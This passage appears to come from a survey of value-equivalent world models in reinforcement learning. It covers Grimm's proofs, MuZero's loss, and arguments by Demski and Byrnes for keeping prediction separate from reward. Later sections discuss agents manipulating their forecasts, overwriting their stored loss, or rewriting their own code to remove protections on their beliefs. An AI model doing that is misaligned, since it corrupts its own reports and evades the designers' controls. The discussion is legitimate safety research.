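The freedom to be inaccurate where value is unaffected helps most when a model is too small to represent the truth. Grimm and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood model can then fail to be value equivalent even though an exactly value-equivalent model of the same size exists. An example slightly adapted from their appendix shows why.

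An agent has a home state and two other states, and it gets a reward of 1 whenever a step ends at home. From either of the other states, every action leads straight home. At home, the only thing that matters is therefore the chance of staying there. The agent has two actions:

| | Stay home | Go to state 2 | Go to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Action 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

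Action 1 is better. But suppose the agent's model has only one parameter per action, θ, the probability of going to state 2, and must split the remaining probability equally between home and state 3. Maximum likelihood sets θ to the true frequency of state 2. For action 2 this happens to give the right probabilities. For action 1 it gives 0.4 for state 2, so the chance of staying home appears to be 0.3, the same as for state 3, and the agent chooses action 2.

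A value-equivalent model sets θ to 0 for action 1. It then gives probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which are exactly right about staying home, and the agent chooses correctly. The model scores about as badly as possible on likelihood, since it gives zero probability to something that happens 40% of the time. The error does no harm because states 2 and 3 are worth the same.

In the paper's version, action 1 has true probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The small model can't assign staying home a probability above 0.5, so no exactly value-equivalent model exists. An agent planning with the closest one still picks action 1, and an agent planning with the maximum-likelihood model still picks action 2. In the long run, action 1 brings a reward on about 71% of steps and action 2 on 62.5%.

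The odd restriction on the model is there to produce this result. To find out whether more ordinary restrictions have a similar effect, Grimm and colleagues trained models on a loss that measures failures of value equivalence directly:

loss = Σ_π Σ_v ‖T_π v − T̃_π v‖

The agent can't calculate T_π v without knowing the environment, so it estimates T_π v from the rewards it received and the values of the states it reached.

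The experiments used three small environments. "Four rooms" is a grid of 68 squares in which a move goes in the intended direction 90% of the time and one corner holds a reward. "Catch" has 250 states and rewards the agent for getting a paddle under a falling ball. The third was cart-pole. In each, the researchers collected a million steps of random behaviour and trained two models on it, one by maximum likelihood (squared error on the next state in cart-pole) and the other on the value-equivalence loss. They planned with each model and measured how well the resulting policy did in the real environment.

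The experiments also limited the models' capacity. In the two grid environments, a model had to sort all the states into a few overlapping categories, each with a single forecast of what comes next. In cart-pole, the model was a neural network with a comparable limit on its layers.

In the first set of tests, on four rooms and catch, the loss used the true value functions of randomly generated policies. The value-equivalent models led to better policies at every capacity, and the difference was largest for the most restricted models. These results, averaged over 30 runs, fit the theory well. However, a learning agent would not have the true value functions, so the value-equivalent models had an advantage unrelated to the form of the loss.

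The second set of tests is more convincing because it used only functions the agent could represent itself. In catch, these were indicators for groups of similar states, and in cart-pole, they were five randomly initialized neural networks, replaced at every training step. Across 30 runs, value equivalence again did better in most settings. Neither set of tests changed the reward after training, which is when the A, B and C example goes wrong.

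### Value-aware model learning, and a flaw in sampled losses

Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues had proposed a similar loss several years earlier under the name value-aware model learning. As Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes it, the 2017 version is

loss = max over v in 𝒱 of ‖P̂v − Pv‖

where P̂v is the expected value of the next state according to the model, Pv is the true expected value, and 𝒱 is a chosen class of value functions. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.) The loss scores a model by the value function that it handles worst. That is a cautious standard when nobody knows which value function the agent will end up with, but the worst case can be expensive to find. In 2018 Farahmand replaced it with the agent's current value estimate. This work concentrated on how to minimize the loss and how far errors can spread, whereas Grimm and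 colleagues asked which models would count as good enough.

Rawat also describes a 2025 analysis by Voelcker and colleagues, which found that the usual sampled versions of these losses, including MuZero's, can be lower for a wrong model than for the true one. The states A and B show how this can happen if C is now worth 3.5, so that a model that always predicts C overrates the action. Suppose training draws one next state from the model, observes one real next state, and squares the difference between their values. With the true model, the two values match half the time, for an error of 0, and differ by 2 the other half, for an error of 4, so the average loss is 2. The false model's error is 2.25 when the real state is A and 0.25 when it is B, which averages 1.25. Training would therefore select the false model, even though it gets the expected value wrong.

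The true model scores badly because the loss penalizes it for being random, although the world is random too. Voelcker and colleagues proposed a correction that removes this kind of error on average. Even with this correction, training a model only on values does not ensure that it stays accurate once the agent's policy changes.

### Proper value equivalence

In the original theory, the designer has to choose both the functions and the policies. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to choose the functions. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy in the set has the same value, in every state, in the model as in the environment. The model's individual updates may be wrong for other functions, as long as the long-run values are correct.

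Under this definition, more than one model usually remains acceptable, even when the definition covers every policy. If a tree waving in the background of a robot's camera image never affects reward, it never affects any policy's value, so a proper value-equivalent model can have the tree do anything. Ordinary value equivalence would require the model to get the tree right once it covers all possible functions, because some of those functions depend on the tree.

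In the Four Rooms environment, the researchers picked one of these models at random and simulated the best policy in it. The simulated agent often moved diagonally, which the real one never allows. The false moves balanced out so that every policy still had its true value.

Any of these models is good enough for planning if every policy has the same value in the model as in the world, because the best policy in the model is then also the best in the world. Matching the values of only the deterministic policies, which never choose actions at random, is also enough. This weaker requirement allows a wider range of models, which led to better plans in the four rooms environment when capacity was limited.

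The condition is still very demanding. A designer can't safely leave out even one deterministic policy, because it might be the only optimal one and the model might undervalue it. Four rooms has 4⁶⁸ deterministic policies, or about 9 × 10⁴⁰. The guarantee also assumes a fixed reward. A proper value-equivalent model remains usable however the agent's behavior changes, but it may be useless if the owner starts to reward the robot for watching the tree.

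### MuZero's loss and what the theory proves about it

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, the best-known agent of this kind. Its model has three parts. A representation network turns recent observations into a latent state. A dynamics network takes a latent state and an action and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state. A prediction network takes a latent state and predicts its value and the probability of each action. To choose a move, MuZero searches possible sequences of actions inside this model, using 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

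For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the observations up to its starting point, and runs the model forward for five steps using the actions that the agent really took. The loss is

Σ_k [ℓ_r(reward) + ℓ_v(value) + ℓ_p(policy)] + c‖θ‖²

where *k* runs from 0 to 5 and each of the three terms compares a forecast with a target. The reward target is the reward that the agent received. In board games the value target is the final result, and in Atari it is the sum of the next few discounted rewards plus a discounted estimate of what follows. The policy target is how often the search tried each action. The last term keeps the parameters θ small.

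This loss doesn't compare a latent state with an image or with the true state of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate. The original version's dynamics network is also deterministic, so it has to do something like replacing A and B with C. When the cleaning robot tries the door, it either ends up in the hall, worth 12, or stays at the dock, worth 4. A deterministic model trained on squared error would represent the outcome as a single latent state worth 8. That gives the correct value for going, 0.5 × 8 = 4, although no real state is worth 8. But the search can't plan one action for an open door and another for a shut one. As Rawat notes, Antonoglou and colleagues dealt with this in 2022 by adding a separate step for chance.

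MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best agent, which had no world model. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the games.

The reward and value terms both produce reward-prediction gradients. The reward term trains the dynamics and representation networks, and the value term also trains the prediction network, so together they train the whole world model. The policy term is harder to classify because its gradient trains the model's predictions to match the search results, but the search favours actions with high estimated returns. The pursuit of reward therefore has some influence on the latent states.

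Grimm and colleagues tried to explain MuZero's success by showing that its loss limits a failure of proper value equivalence. They analysed a simplified loss with squared errors and no policy term, and they assumed that the values from the search equal the network's own estimates. The argument has three steps:

1. Random variation can only add to an average squared error. The loss is therefore at least as large as the squared errors in the average forecasts of reward and value.
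2. The failure of proper value equivalence is at most a weighted sum of those same errors. This step needs a smoothness assumption, that the value estimate can't be wildly wrong in rarely visited states while being accurate in common ones.
3. It follows that some constant times the loss is at least the square of the failure.

If the loss falls to a hundredth of what it was, the guaranteed limit on the failure falls to a tenth.

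The result holds only for the agent's current policy, whereas the guarantee of optimal planning requires it to hold for all deterministic policies. To narrow the gap, the researchers stored some of MuZero's earlier policies with their value estimates and added a loss for those too. This slightly improved the median score in a shortened training run on the 57 Atari games. The theory plausibly explains why MuZero's loss works, but it doesn't prove that a trained MuZero is value equivalent in any strong sense. Papers such as *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) have examined that question directly.

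Another difficulty is that the model learns from the agent's value estimates, which are poor when the agent is new. The 2021 paper gives a second bound, which covers the resulting error. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and both the model and the environment run for five steps. If the value estimate is off by 1, the model can match its training targets perfectly and still miss proper value equivalence by as much as 1.9.

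Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model so that an imagined state would give the same action values (the expected return from taking each action in that state) as the real one. Early value estimates were too inaccurate to train the model alone, so they added a loss for predicting the next latent state.

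### What a general agent has to get right

In the methods described so far, the designer chooses the policies and functions that a model must handle. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at enough different goals must meet a similar requirement, whatever its designer intended.

They consider an agent that receives a goal and then acts. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. The number *n* is the goal's depth. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Their theorem states that the agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

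|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices, without inspecting its internals. To learn how often the robot's door opens, we can offer the robot a choice between two goals: finding the door open at most *k* times in 100 tries, or finding it open more than *k* times. The robot's first action commits it to one goal, and a competent robot chooses the one it is more likely to achieve. As *k* increases, the robot switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*". If it switches at around 50, the door must open about half the time.

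With δ = 0.1 and a true probability of 0.5, the theorem guarantees that the estimate is within 0.075 of the truth at a depth of 101 and within 0.024 at a depth of 1,001. For rare events, the bound is much looser relative to the probability. If the true probability is 0.001, the error at a depth of 101 could be about 0.005, five times the probability. A very capable agent can therefore be badly wrong about events that almost never happen.

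The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and, when δ is below one half, to agents that act randomly. It also shows that competence at a much smaller family of goals is enough.

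In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate transition probabilities from trained agents, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth, as the theory predicts. They also prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal that concerns only the next step while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, so recovering them requires deeper goals.

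The theorem is compatible with proper value equivalence, which allows many false models that all lead to optimal behaviour, because the two cover different ranges of tasks. Proper value equivalence holds the reward fixed, so a model can have a tree do anything if the tree never affects the reward. The goals in the theorem can mention any state, including one in which the tree leans to the left, so an agent that is good at all of them can't ignore the tree. The more varied an agent's goals, the less of its environment it can model inaccurately and still achieve them.

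The theorem is about what an observer can work out from the agent's behaviour, not about the component engineers call its world model. In an agent like MuZero, some of the information could be in the network that proposes actions, while the dynamics network remains false in ways that don't show in the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that an agent uses the recovered model to plan, or established what the agent can be said to know.

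## The case that separate training does the work of involuntary belief

In value-equivalent training, reward determines which parts of the world a model has to get right. One objection is that the part of an agent that represents the facts should change only in response to the facts, as human belief supposedly does. This objection has little to do with how well the agent plans.

### Optimizing in one direction

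Suppose the cleaning robot forecasts a 90% chance that the door is open, when it is open half the time. The robot could make its forecast more accurate by learning to lower its estimate, but it could also do so by wedging the door open, without learning anything.

Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) describes truth-seeking as optimization "only in one direction". When beliefs and reality don't match, we change the beliefs, whereas with preferences we change the world to match what we want.

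It is not obvious how an optimizer could ignore one of the two directions. Demski's answer is that a network's parameters can affect its loss through two channels. One is the quality of each prediction, taking the data as given. The other is any effect that the predictions have on the data. If *p* is the robot's forecast, *q* is the true chance that the door is open and *L* is the average loss, then

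dL/dp = ∂L/∂p + (∂L/∂q) × (dq/dp)

Ordinary training follows the first term and ignores the second, as though *q* were wrapped in a stop-gradient.

Ordinary training and an optimizer that follows both terms can lead to different beliefs. Suppose a helpful child overhears the forecast and holds the door open more often when the robot is more confident, so that *q* = 0.3 + 0.5*p*. Ordinary training on squared error settles at *p* = 0.6, where the forecast is exactly right and the average loss is 0.24. An optimizer that followed both terms would push the forecast up to 1. The door would then be open 80% of the time, and the loss would fall to 0.20 because the door's state would vary less. But the robot would be certain that the door is open, even though it would be closed 20% of the time.

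Demski also explains why ordinary training rarely produces such manipulation. If a network could make question 2 much easier by answering question 1 slightly worse, training would weaken whatever produced the worse answer to question 1. The gain on question 2 would strengthen whatever produced the good answer there, including parts of the network that had nothing to do with the manipulation. The parts responsible for the manipulation would therefore be weakened for the full loss on question 1 but strengthened for only some of the gain on question 2. Manipulation can survive if the same parts happen to produce both answers, but Demski considers that arrangement fragile. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, credits earlier actions with later rewards, so it can reinforce an action that lowers reward at first but raises it later.

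In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai objected that training in one direction might still produce a system that optimizes in both. A network could come to treat low loss as a goal in the real world, and a capable enough network could exploit a flaw in its computer to overwrite the stored loss. Another commenter replied that such a complicated goal was unlikely to arise, and Demski was inclined to agree. The objection matters most for very capable predictors and less for a world model like Dreamer's, which only supplies forecasts to the agent's policy.

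### The gradient gap

A second essay by Demski, *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), gives a reason to protect the predictive part of an agent even if the agent's only purpose is to collect reward.

If the robot tries the door and finds it shut, the estimate *p* should go down a little. How the policy should change isn't clear, because the robot got no reward but doesn't know what waiting would have brought. When a reward does arrive, the robot may not know which of its earlier actions earned it. In Demski's terms, prediction gets its gradients "for free" and action does not, and this difference is the gradient gap.

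Agents usually close the gap by learning to predict first. In actor-critic learning, which Dreamer uses, the policy learns from the critic's estimates of the return. Under the policy "always go", the dock is worth 4. If the robot waits once and then resumes that policy, its expected return is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The critic's estimates therefore show that waiting was a mistake, even though it brought an immediate reward and going never does.

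This works only if the critic is trained to be accurate. If training rewarded the critic for giving high estimates, its estimates would rise regardless of what the robot did, and the policy would have nothing useful to learn from. Demski concludes that we seem "doomed" to use a two-level system, in which an "incorruptible" epistemic system learns to predict and its predictions supply the learning signal for action.

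Demski's history of the field describes a case where credit assignment did become corrupted. In the 1970s, John Holland began work on classifier systems, programs made up of many small rules that gave each other credit for useful work. Under an early scheme, each rule passed some of its credit back to the rules that had activated it. Some rules accumulated a lot of credit by activating useful rules without contributing anything themselves, and researchers found this hard to prevent.

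The gradient gap is probably the best argument for separation, because it doesn't assume that true beliefs are valuable in themselves. An agent that corrupts its predictions loses the means of improving its actions. But the argument supports blocking only the return gradient. A critic has to learn from reward, and so does any world model that forecasts reward. Even MuZero's reward and value losses are compatible with Demski's protected system, as long as they train the forecasts to be correct.

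It is also less clear that action always needs a separate predictor, though a protected one may be an efficient way to learn to act. Policy-gradient methods can reinforce every action in proportion to the reward that followed it. Many of these updates are wrong, but the errors average out if the agent meets similar situations often enough. Evolution also selects behaviour directly, through reproductive success. Demski acknowledges both cases, calls the essay "slightly crazy" and finds the two-level arrangement unsatisfying.

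### Why wanting a full wallet doesn't fill it

In *Valence & Beliefs*, Steven Byrnes (2023) argues that the human brain has a similar division. People don't spend all day opening an empty wallet and expecting each time to find it full of cash. Byrnes takes this as a sign that the brain has effective ways of limiting wishful thinking.

On this account, the brain's world model learns by self-supervised learning: it predicts upcoming sensory input and updates when the prediction is wrong. Reinforcement learning is a separate process that uses reward to select actions and plans. Someone who looks into an empty wallet therefore comes to believe that it is empty, however unwelcome that is, because sensory evidence updates the belief whether or not the change brings more reward.

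Byrnes applies this to a political belief, writing that someone who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent "can't just will" the belief into existence without any evidence. Byrnes adds in a footnote that very poor evidence can be enough, and also notes that people can get around this limit by choosing what to read and pay attention to.

Reward still has a place in this world model. Byrnes suggests that the model treats valence, his term for the brain's signal of how good or bad a thought or plan seems, as another sense to predict, along with sight or hunger. The brain would then have something like a reward-prediction gradient in its world model but no return gradient, which is the same distinction that the gradient gap supports.

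The wallet is only modest evidence for this mechanism. Even if reward trained beliefs directly, a belief that kept sending people back to an empty wallet might disappear, because acting on it would only disappoint them. Byrnes notes that people rarely reason wishfully about whether they packed an umbrella, since they get wet if they are wrong, but do so much more about politics, where being wrong does them little immediate harm. A better test would be a pleasant belief that is harmless to hold but conflicts with what the person perceives. Byrnes makes a weaker claim about AI, doubting that anyone can build a practical general system in which desires have no effect at all on beliefs.

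### Four ways to keep the signals apart

Engineers can build this kind of separation in several ways. The simplest is to give the world model its own parameters and its own loss. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, show what can go wrong when a single model covers both the agent's actions and the world's responses. In their example, an agent chooses once between two actions:

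| | First possible outcome | Second possible outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Each action's two outcomes are equally likely. Action 2 is better on average and in the worst case. But a planner that searches over whole sequences of actions and outcomes will pick "action 1, then 10", as though it could choose the outcome as well as the action. A policy trained to produce whatever action usually precedes a given return makes the same mistake when given a target return of 10, because only action 1 ever leads to 10. Villaflor and colleagues describe such methods as "biased to believe that the environment will cooperate with them."

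The model in this example may predict every outcome correctly. The error comes from selecting a lucky outcome along with the action. Villaflor and colleagues therefore trained one model of the policy and another of the world, then searched for behaviour that does well even under the worst future the world model predicts. Their method did better on a range of simulated driving tasks, but it needed both the separate models and the more cautious search.

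Separate losses can still train the same network. *FlowMPC* (2026) describes a robot controller with one loss for predicting what happens next and others for reward, value and imitation. In one version, the model receives a fixed description of the robot's state, so the losses share no learned encoder. In the other, an encoder learns the latent state, which all the losses shape. *HarmonyDream* (2023) makes a similar point about Dreamer, whose image and reward losses affect each other through a shared representation. Separate losses keep the reward-prediction gradient out of the world model only if the losses share no network that belongs to the model.

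The second method blocks that shared route with a stop-gradient. The reward head, the small network that predicts reward, takes the latent state as input and still learns from its own loss, but that loss can't change how the encoder or the dynamics network produces the state. Those two networks have to learn from another objective, such as predicting images. If the resulting latent state omits something that reward depends on, the reward head can't recover it.

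A programmer has to decide separately for each output whether its gradients can change the shared network. In *CausalDreamer*, for example, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model built like Dreamer 4, with one head for rewards and another for imitating recorded actions. They stopped the gradients from the imitation head, so learning to copy the demonstrators' behaviour did not change the shared network, but they let the gradients from the reward head through.

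The third method is to hold the world model fixed while the policy learns, as the original Dreamer did. Hafner and colleagues explain that the actor's gradient starts at the predicted values and runs back through the predicted rewards and latent states to the actions. A stop-gradient on the latent states would block this gradient, so Dreamer lets it pass through the world model but uses it to update only the actor.

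In the robot example, holding *p* fixed during policy learning prevents wishful bias. "Always go" appears to be worth 20*p*/(2 + *p*), and the derivative of that formula at the true value of *p* = 0.5 is 6.4. If the return gradient could also change *p*, one step with a step size of 0.01 would raise *p* to 0.564 and the apparent value of "always go" from 4 to about 4.4. Further steps would take *p* to 1, where "always go" appears to be worth 6.67, even though the door would still be open only half the time.

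Holding the model fixed at this stage does not change what it learned earlier. Dreamer's reward-prediction loss trains the world model before the policy uses it, and biased data can make a model optimistic even if it receives no gradient from the return. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot world model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations. The model's predictions resembled success for 27 of 30 action sequences that had failed on a physical arm.

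Dreamer 4 also freezes its world model while the policy learns. In a footnote, Hafner and colleagues say that fine-tuning the whole network at this stage brings small additional benefits but takes more computation. Fine-tuning also requires continued training on the prediction and reward losses, or the network may lose what it learned from them. Freezing therefore slightly reduces performance, and its stated advantage is that it saves computation, not that it protects beliefs.

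The fourth method restricts attention. Dreamer 4's world model is a transformer, a network that represents a situation as many small vectors called tokens. In each layer, a token collects information from the tokens it attends to. Agent tokens carry the current task, such as finding a diamond, and feed the policy and reward heads. They can attend to the tokens for images and actions, but those tokens can't attend back, so information about the task doesn't reach the forecasts.

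Hafner and colleagues call this restriction crucial for avoiding "causal confusion". In recordings, players looking for a diamond are more likely to find one than players building a house. A model that received the task as input might learn to predict diamonds because the agent was looking for them. This resembles the planner's mistake about action 1, where wanting a result of 10 made it look like something the agent could count on. With the restriction, the task can affect the predicted future only through the agent's actions.

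However, one-way attention doesn't block either reward gradient. The reward head takes the agent tokens as input, and these attend to the image tokens, so the gradient of a reward-prediction error can flow back through both and change the shared network. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) built a smaller version of Dreamer 4 and trained its reward head "with gradients backpropagated through the dynamics model". Dreamer 4's world model has no access to the current task when it makes a forecast, but earlier training on rewards has helped shape the network that makes it.

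| Method | Return gradient | Reward-prediction gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Separate loss and parameters | Blocked if the policy's loss updates only the policy | Blocked only if the reward loss shares no part of the world model |
| Stop-gradient before the reward head | Needs a separate block | Blocked |
| Model fixed while the policy learns | Blocked | Allowed in the model's own training |
| One-way attention | Not blocked | Not blocked |

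All four methods assume that engineers know which parameters belong to the world model. These are easy to identify in Dreamer, because its designers assigned them to the world model, but harder to identify in a single large network that has learned many abilities at once. In the discussion of *in highly contingent defense of interpretability in the loop*, one reader suggested sending certain reward updates only to "parameters responsible for desires and not beliefs", but said it was unclear whether such parameters exist.

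### How close the likeness is

Demski and Byrnes do not present their ideas as versions of doxastic involuntarism, though Byrnes comes close when he says that one can't simply will a belief. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) applies involuntarism to AI, but it focuses on moral responsibility and doesn't discuss gradients. Treating separate training as a counterpart of involuntary belief is therefore an interpretation, and it fits better in some respects than in others.

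Suppose the eccentric who offered to rescue the miners now offers the robot a reward of 100 whenever its estimate *p* is above 0.9. The robot can wait, go or clean, and none of these actions sets *p*. If its model is also fixed while the policy learns, the offer can't change *p* through the return gradient either. Like the miners, the robot then has a strong incentive to hold a belief and no direct way to adopt it.

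But the miners can try to believe and fail. Involuntarism concerns what happens when someone decides to form a belief, and the robot never makes such a decision because its designers left believing off its list of actions. Involuntarism is therefore true of the robot only trivially, as it is of a thermostat. Gradient barriers limit what training does to the robot, not how it deliberates. One-way attention comes a little closer to involuntarism, since it operates every time the model makes a forecast, but it too restricts the flow of information rather than anything the agent attempts.

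Separate training is in one respect a stronger barrier than the involuntariness of human belief, because it also protects against unintended wishful thinking, at least when it arises from a return gradient. People often believe what they would like to be true without deciding to, and an involuntarist can accept this. A return gradient acting on a world model would have much the same effect, because it would gradually and unintentionally shift the agent's beliefs towards pleasant conclusions. Separate training blocks that gradient.

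Separate training is weaker than involuntary belief in that a programmer can remove it, by deleting a stop-gradient or unfreezing a network in a line or two of code. *In Search of Doxastic Involuntarism* describes two imaginary kinds of pill that would do something similar to people. One plants a belief directly. The other changes a person's standards of evidence, so that a football team's losing record seems to show that it will win the championship. Overwriting *p* corresponds to the first pill. Letting the return gradient train *p* is something like the second, because the prospect of reward then counts in favour of a belief as evidence would.

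At present, a person usually edits the code. Ma and Valton suggest that future AI systems might control their own beliefs more than people do, for example by deleting information from memory, which no human can do at will. They hold that, for now, a system's designers or deployers generally bear the moral responsibility for its beliefs. An agent that could edit its own training code would be like a patient with a supply of the pills, and a stop-gradient would restrain it only while it chose to leave the code alone.

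The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* defines involuntarism as the view that none of our beliefs are voluntary, so a single voluntary belief would refute it. A single counterexample would likewise refute the claim that reward cannot alter a world model. Reward can alter the model through the reward-prediction gradient if the model shares an encoder with the reward predictor, or through the return gradient if a policy loss also updates the model.

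Separate training resembles Alston's form of involuntarism more than the other main form. Alston attributes the barrier to believing at will to human psychology, while an engineer builds the barrier in separate training, and neither barrier follows from the concept of belief.

Williams's remarks about machines still give some reason to think that separate training matters philosophically. He required even B-states to have a regular connection with the environment. Training *p* on what happens at the door provides that connection, and training it on the return gradient would weaken it. A follower of Williams could therefore accept that the separation depends on a programmer's choice and still regard it as part of what makes *p* something like a belief about the door.

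## The case against walling beliefs off from purposes

An agent can learn what is true from evidence, but evidence alone doesn't determine what is worth finding out. The cleaning robot could study its door, the grain of the floorboards or the flicker of the hall light. Each would supply endless data, but only the door matters to its reward. Demski, who argued that learning to act seems to need an incorruptible predictor, also gives two reasons to be unhappy with that conclusion.

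### What a bounded agent should study

The first reason is that an agent has to concentrate on predicting important things and limit how much it processes the rest. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski notes that a strict two-level system can't do this, because importance is a practical matter and in such a system "we can't allow instrumental concerns to contaminate epistemics".

Classical decision theory makes separating beliefs from purposes look even stranger. According to its complete class theorem, an agent that starts without probabilities, and merely never passes up a change that helps in some cases and hurts in none, ends up acting as though it had them. This gives beliefs a practical justification. But a learning agent that uses predictions to close the gradient gap needs its beliefs before it can learn what is useful, so justifying them this way would be circular.

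*Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) illustrates the relevance problem with an agent that faces many separate decision problems. Each action applies to all of them, the rewards add up, and the reward in the *n*th problem is at most 1/*n*. An agent that tries to learn everything keeps working on the thousandth problem, where it can earn at most 0.001 per step. An agent that can learn only ten problems should learn the first ten, but it can identify them only from the rewards.

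The example slightly understates the loss from neglect, because small rewards add up. With a thousand problems, the last 990 could together be worth 4.6 per step, compared with 2.9 for the first ten. If the limit fell as 1/*n*² instead, the first ten would account for 94% of the total.

The objection is strong against a wall that blocks both the reward-prediction gradient and the return gradient. It is much weaker against a wall that blocks only the return gradient, because a model still trained to predict reward has to represent whatever reward depends on, whether that raises or lowers reward.

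### Can an agent with two aims build its own successor?

Demski's second reason concerns agents that can redesign themselves. An AI system that writes software might write an improved version of itself, which might then do the same. The first system would have reason to ensure that all later versions keep serving its goals. A design "tiles" if an agent with that design would knowingly build, or become, another agent with the same design, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent that is part of the world it reasons about has no special control over its future self. Keeping its own goals over time is much the same problem as building a successor that shares them.

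Yudkowsky and Herreshoff first studied the problem in 2013, using agents that act on logical proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes their set-up as a chain of agents, each of which proves that building the next one will achieve a fixed goal. The difficulty comes from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove false ones too. If the first agent's successor will act only on what it can prove, the first agent has to accept that whatever the successor proves is true before approving it. When both use the same system, that system would have to prove that everything it proves is true, which a consistent system can't do.

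The first agent could trust a successor with a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the last. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two ways to construct endless chains of agents whose deductive power never falls below a chosen level. The obstacle also affects theories of belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two that don't.

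Demski's worry about the two-level agent doesn't rest on Löb's theorem. It is about what the agent would want to change, and it can be spelled out in five steps:

1. A full agent judges everything it can change by the utility that would result, including its own beliefs and learning rules.
2. A two-level agent has a part that aims at accuracy, whatever this does to utility.
3. In some situations, a less accurate belief would bring more utility.
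4. An agent that could redesign itself would therefore sometimes remove the protection, and its design would not tile.
5. Without the protection, its predictions could become corrupt, and it would lose its means of learning to act.

Demski describes the two-level agent as "two different consequentialist agents", one maximizing utility and the other accuracy. Demski suspects that an agent that broke free would destroy the structure that made it an agent, but adds that the two-level structure would be quite natural for an agent that was never meant to optimize in every direction.

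The argument depends mostly on its third step. Suppose the robot's door opens only 10% of the time, so waiting is worth 2 and going is worth 0.95. If the robot let the return gradient raise its estimate *p* to 1, it would start going and lose more than half its return. A robot that used its current, accurate model to evaluate this change to its own code would predict the loss and keep the wall.

The third step does hold when a belief benefits the agent by some route other than the actions it guides. If the rich eccentric pays the robot 100 whenever *p* is above 0.9, corrupting *p* is the better choice even by the accurate model, since the bad decisions that follow lose the robot only about 1. So the tiling argument gives an agent little reason to want ordinary wishful bias, but it does show that a self-modifying agent might remove the wall between its beliefs and its purposes if someone paid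 it to hold a belief.

### Tools, procedures and transparency

One reply under Demski's essay was that an epistemic system can be a tool, like a pocket calculator, which needn't share its user's goals. Byrnes makes the same argument in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), using the chess program AlphaZero. Someone who cares about world peace can enjoy having AlphaZero without wanting to make it care about world peace. Byrnes also writes that if he had full access to the brain's wiring, he would not retrain its sensory processing areas to maximize the reward signal that trains decisions.

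Byrnes imagines a man called Ned whose whole brain learns from one signal, which adjusts every connection to make bad experiences less likely. On a camping trip, Ned hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Afterwards, camping appeals to him less, which is sensible. But the signal also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and makes his visual system less likely to classify the moving black shape as a spider, so he would have good reason not to want it to train his vision.

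The tool reply is conditional, since Byrnes would want AlphaZero to share human goals if it were an arbitrarily powerful goal-seeking agent. Similarly, in the logical work on tiling, *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* argues that an agent can more easily trust a second agent that may only think than one that may also act. For a self-modifying machine, the equivalent could be a limit on which parts of its own code it may rewrite. The machine would be unable to remove this limit, whereas Byrnes describes a wall that the agent wouldn't want to remove.

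Byrnes also accepts that the parts of a divided agent might try to trick or hack each other. Early in training, the planner is too incompetent to undermine the other parts. Later, if all goes well, it understands the design and approves of it. Byrnes calls the period in between the Fraught Valley, when the planner is capable enough to corrupt the other parts but doesn't yet see why it shouldn't. Byrnes hopes to shorten this period by making corruption harder and instilling good motives sooner, and expects this to be "a terrifying awful mess".

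Another reader objected that the predictive part isn't an agent. A standard predictor follows a fixed procedure that happens to improve accuracy, rather than searching through possible actions for the one that will make it most accurate. Demski agreed and admitted overdramatizing the point. The two-level system has only one agent, which sits on top of machinery that isn't an agent and doesn't plan ahead.

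That answers the objection that there are two agents, but not the worry about removing the protection, because the agent on top must still be unable to manipulate the machinery freely. The same reader noted that people solve hard integrals by searching through possible manipulations, much as they search through plans. Demski took this as a sign that very capable agents need to be able to choose how they think without biasing their conclusions.

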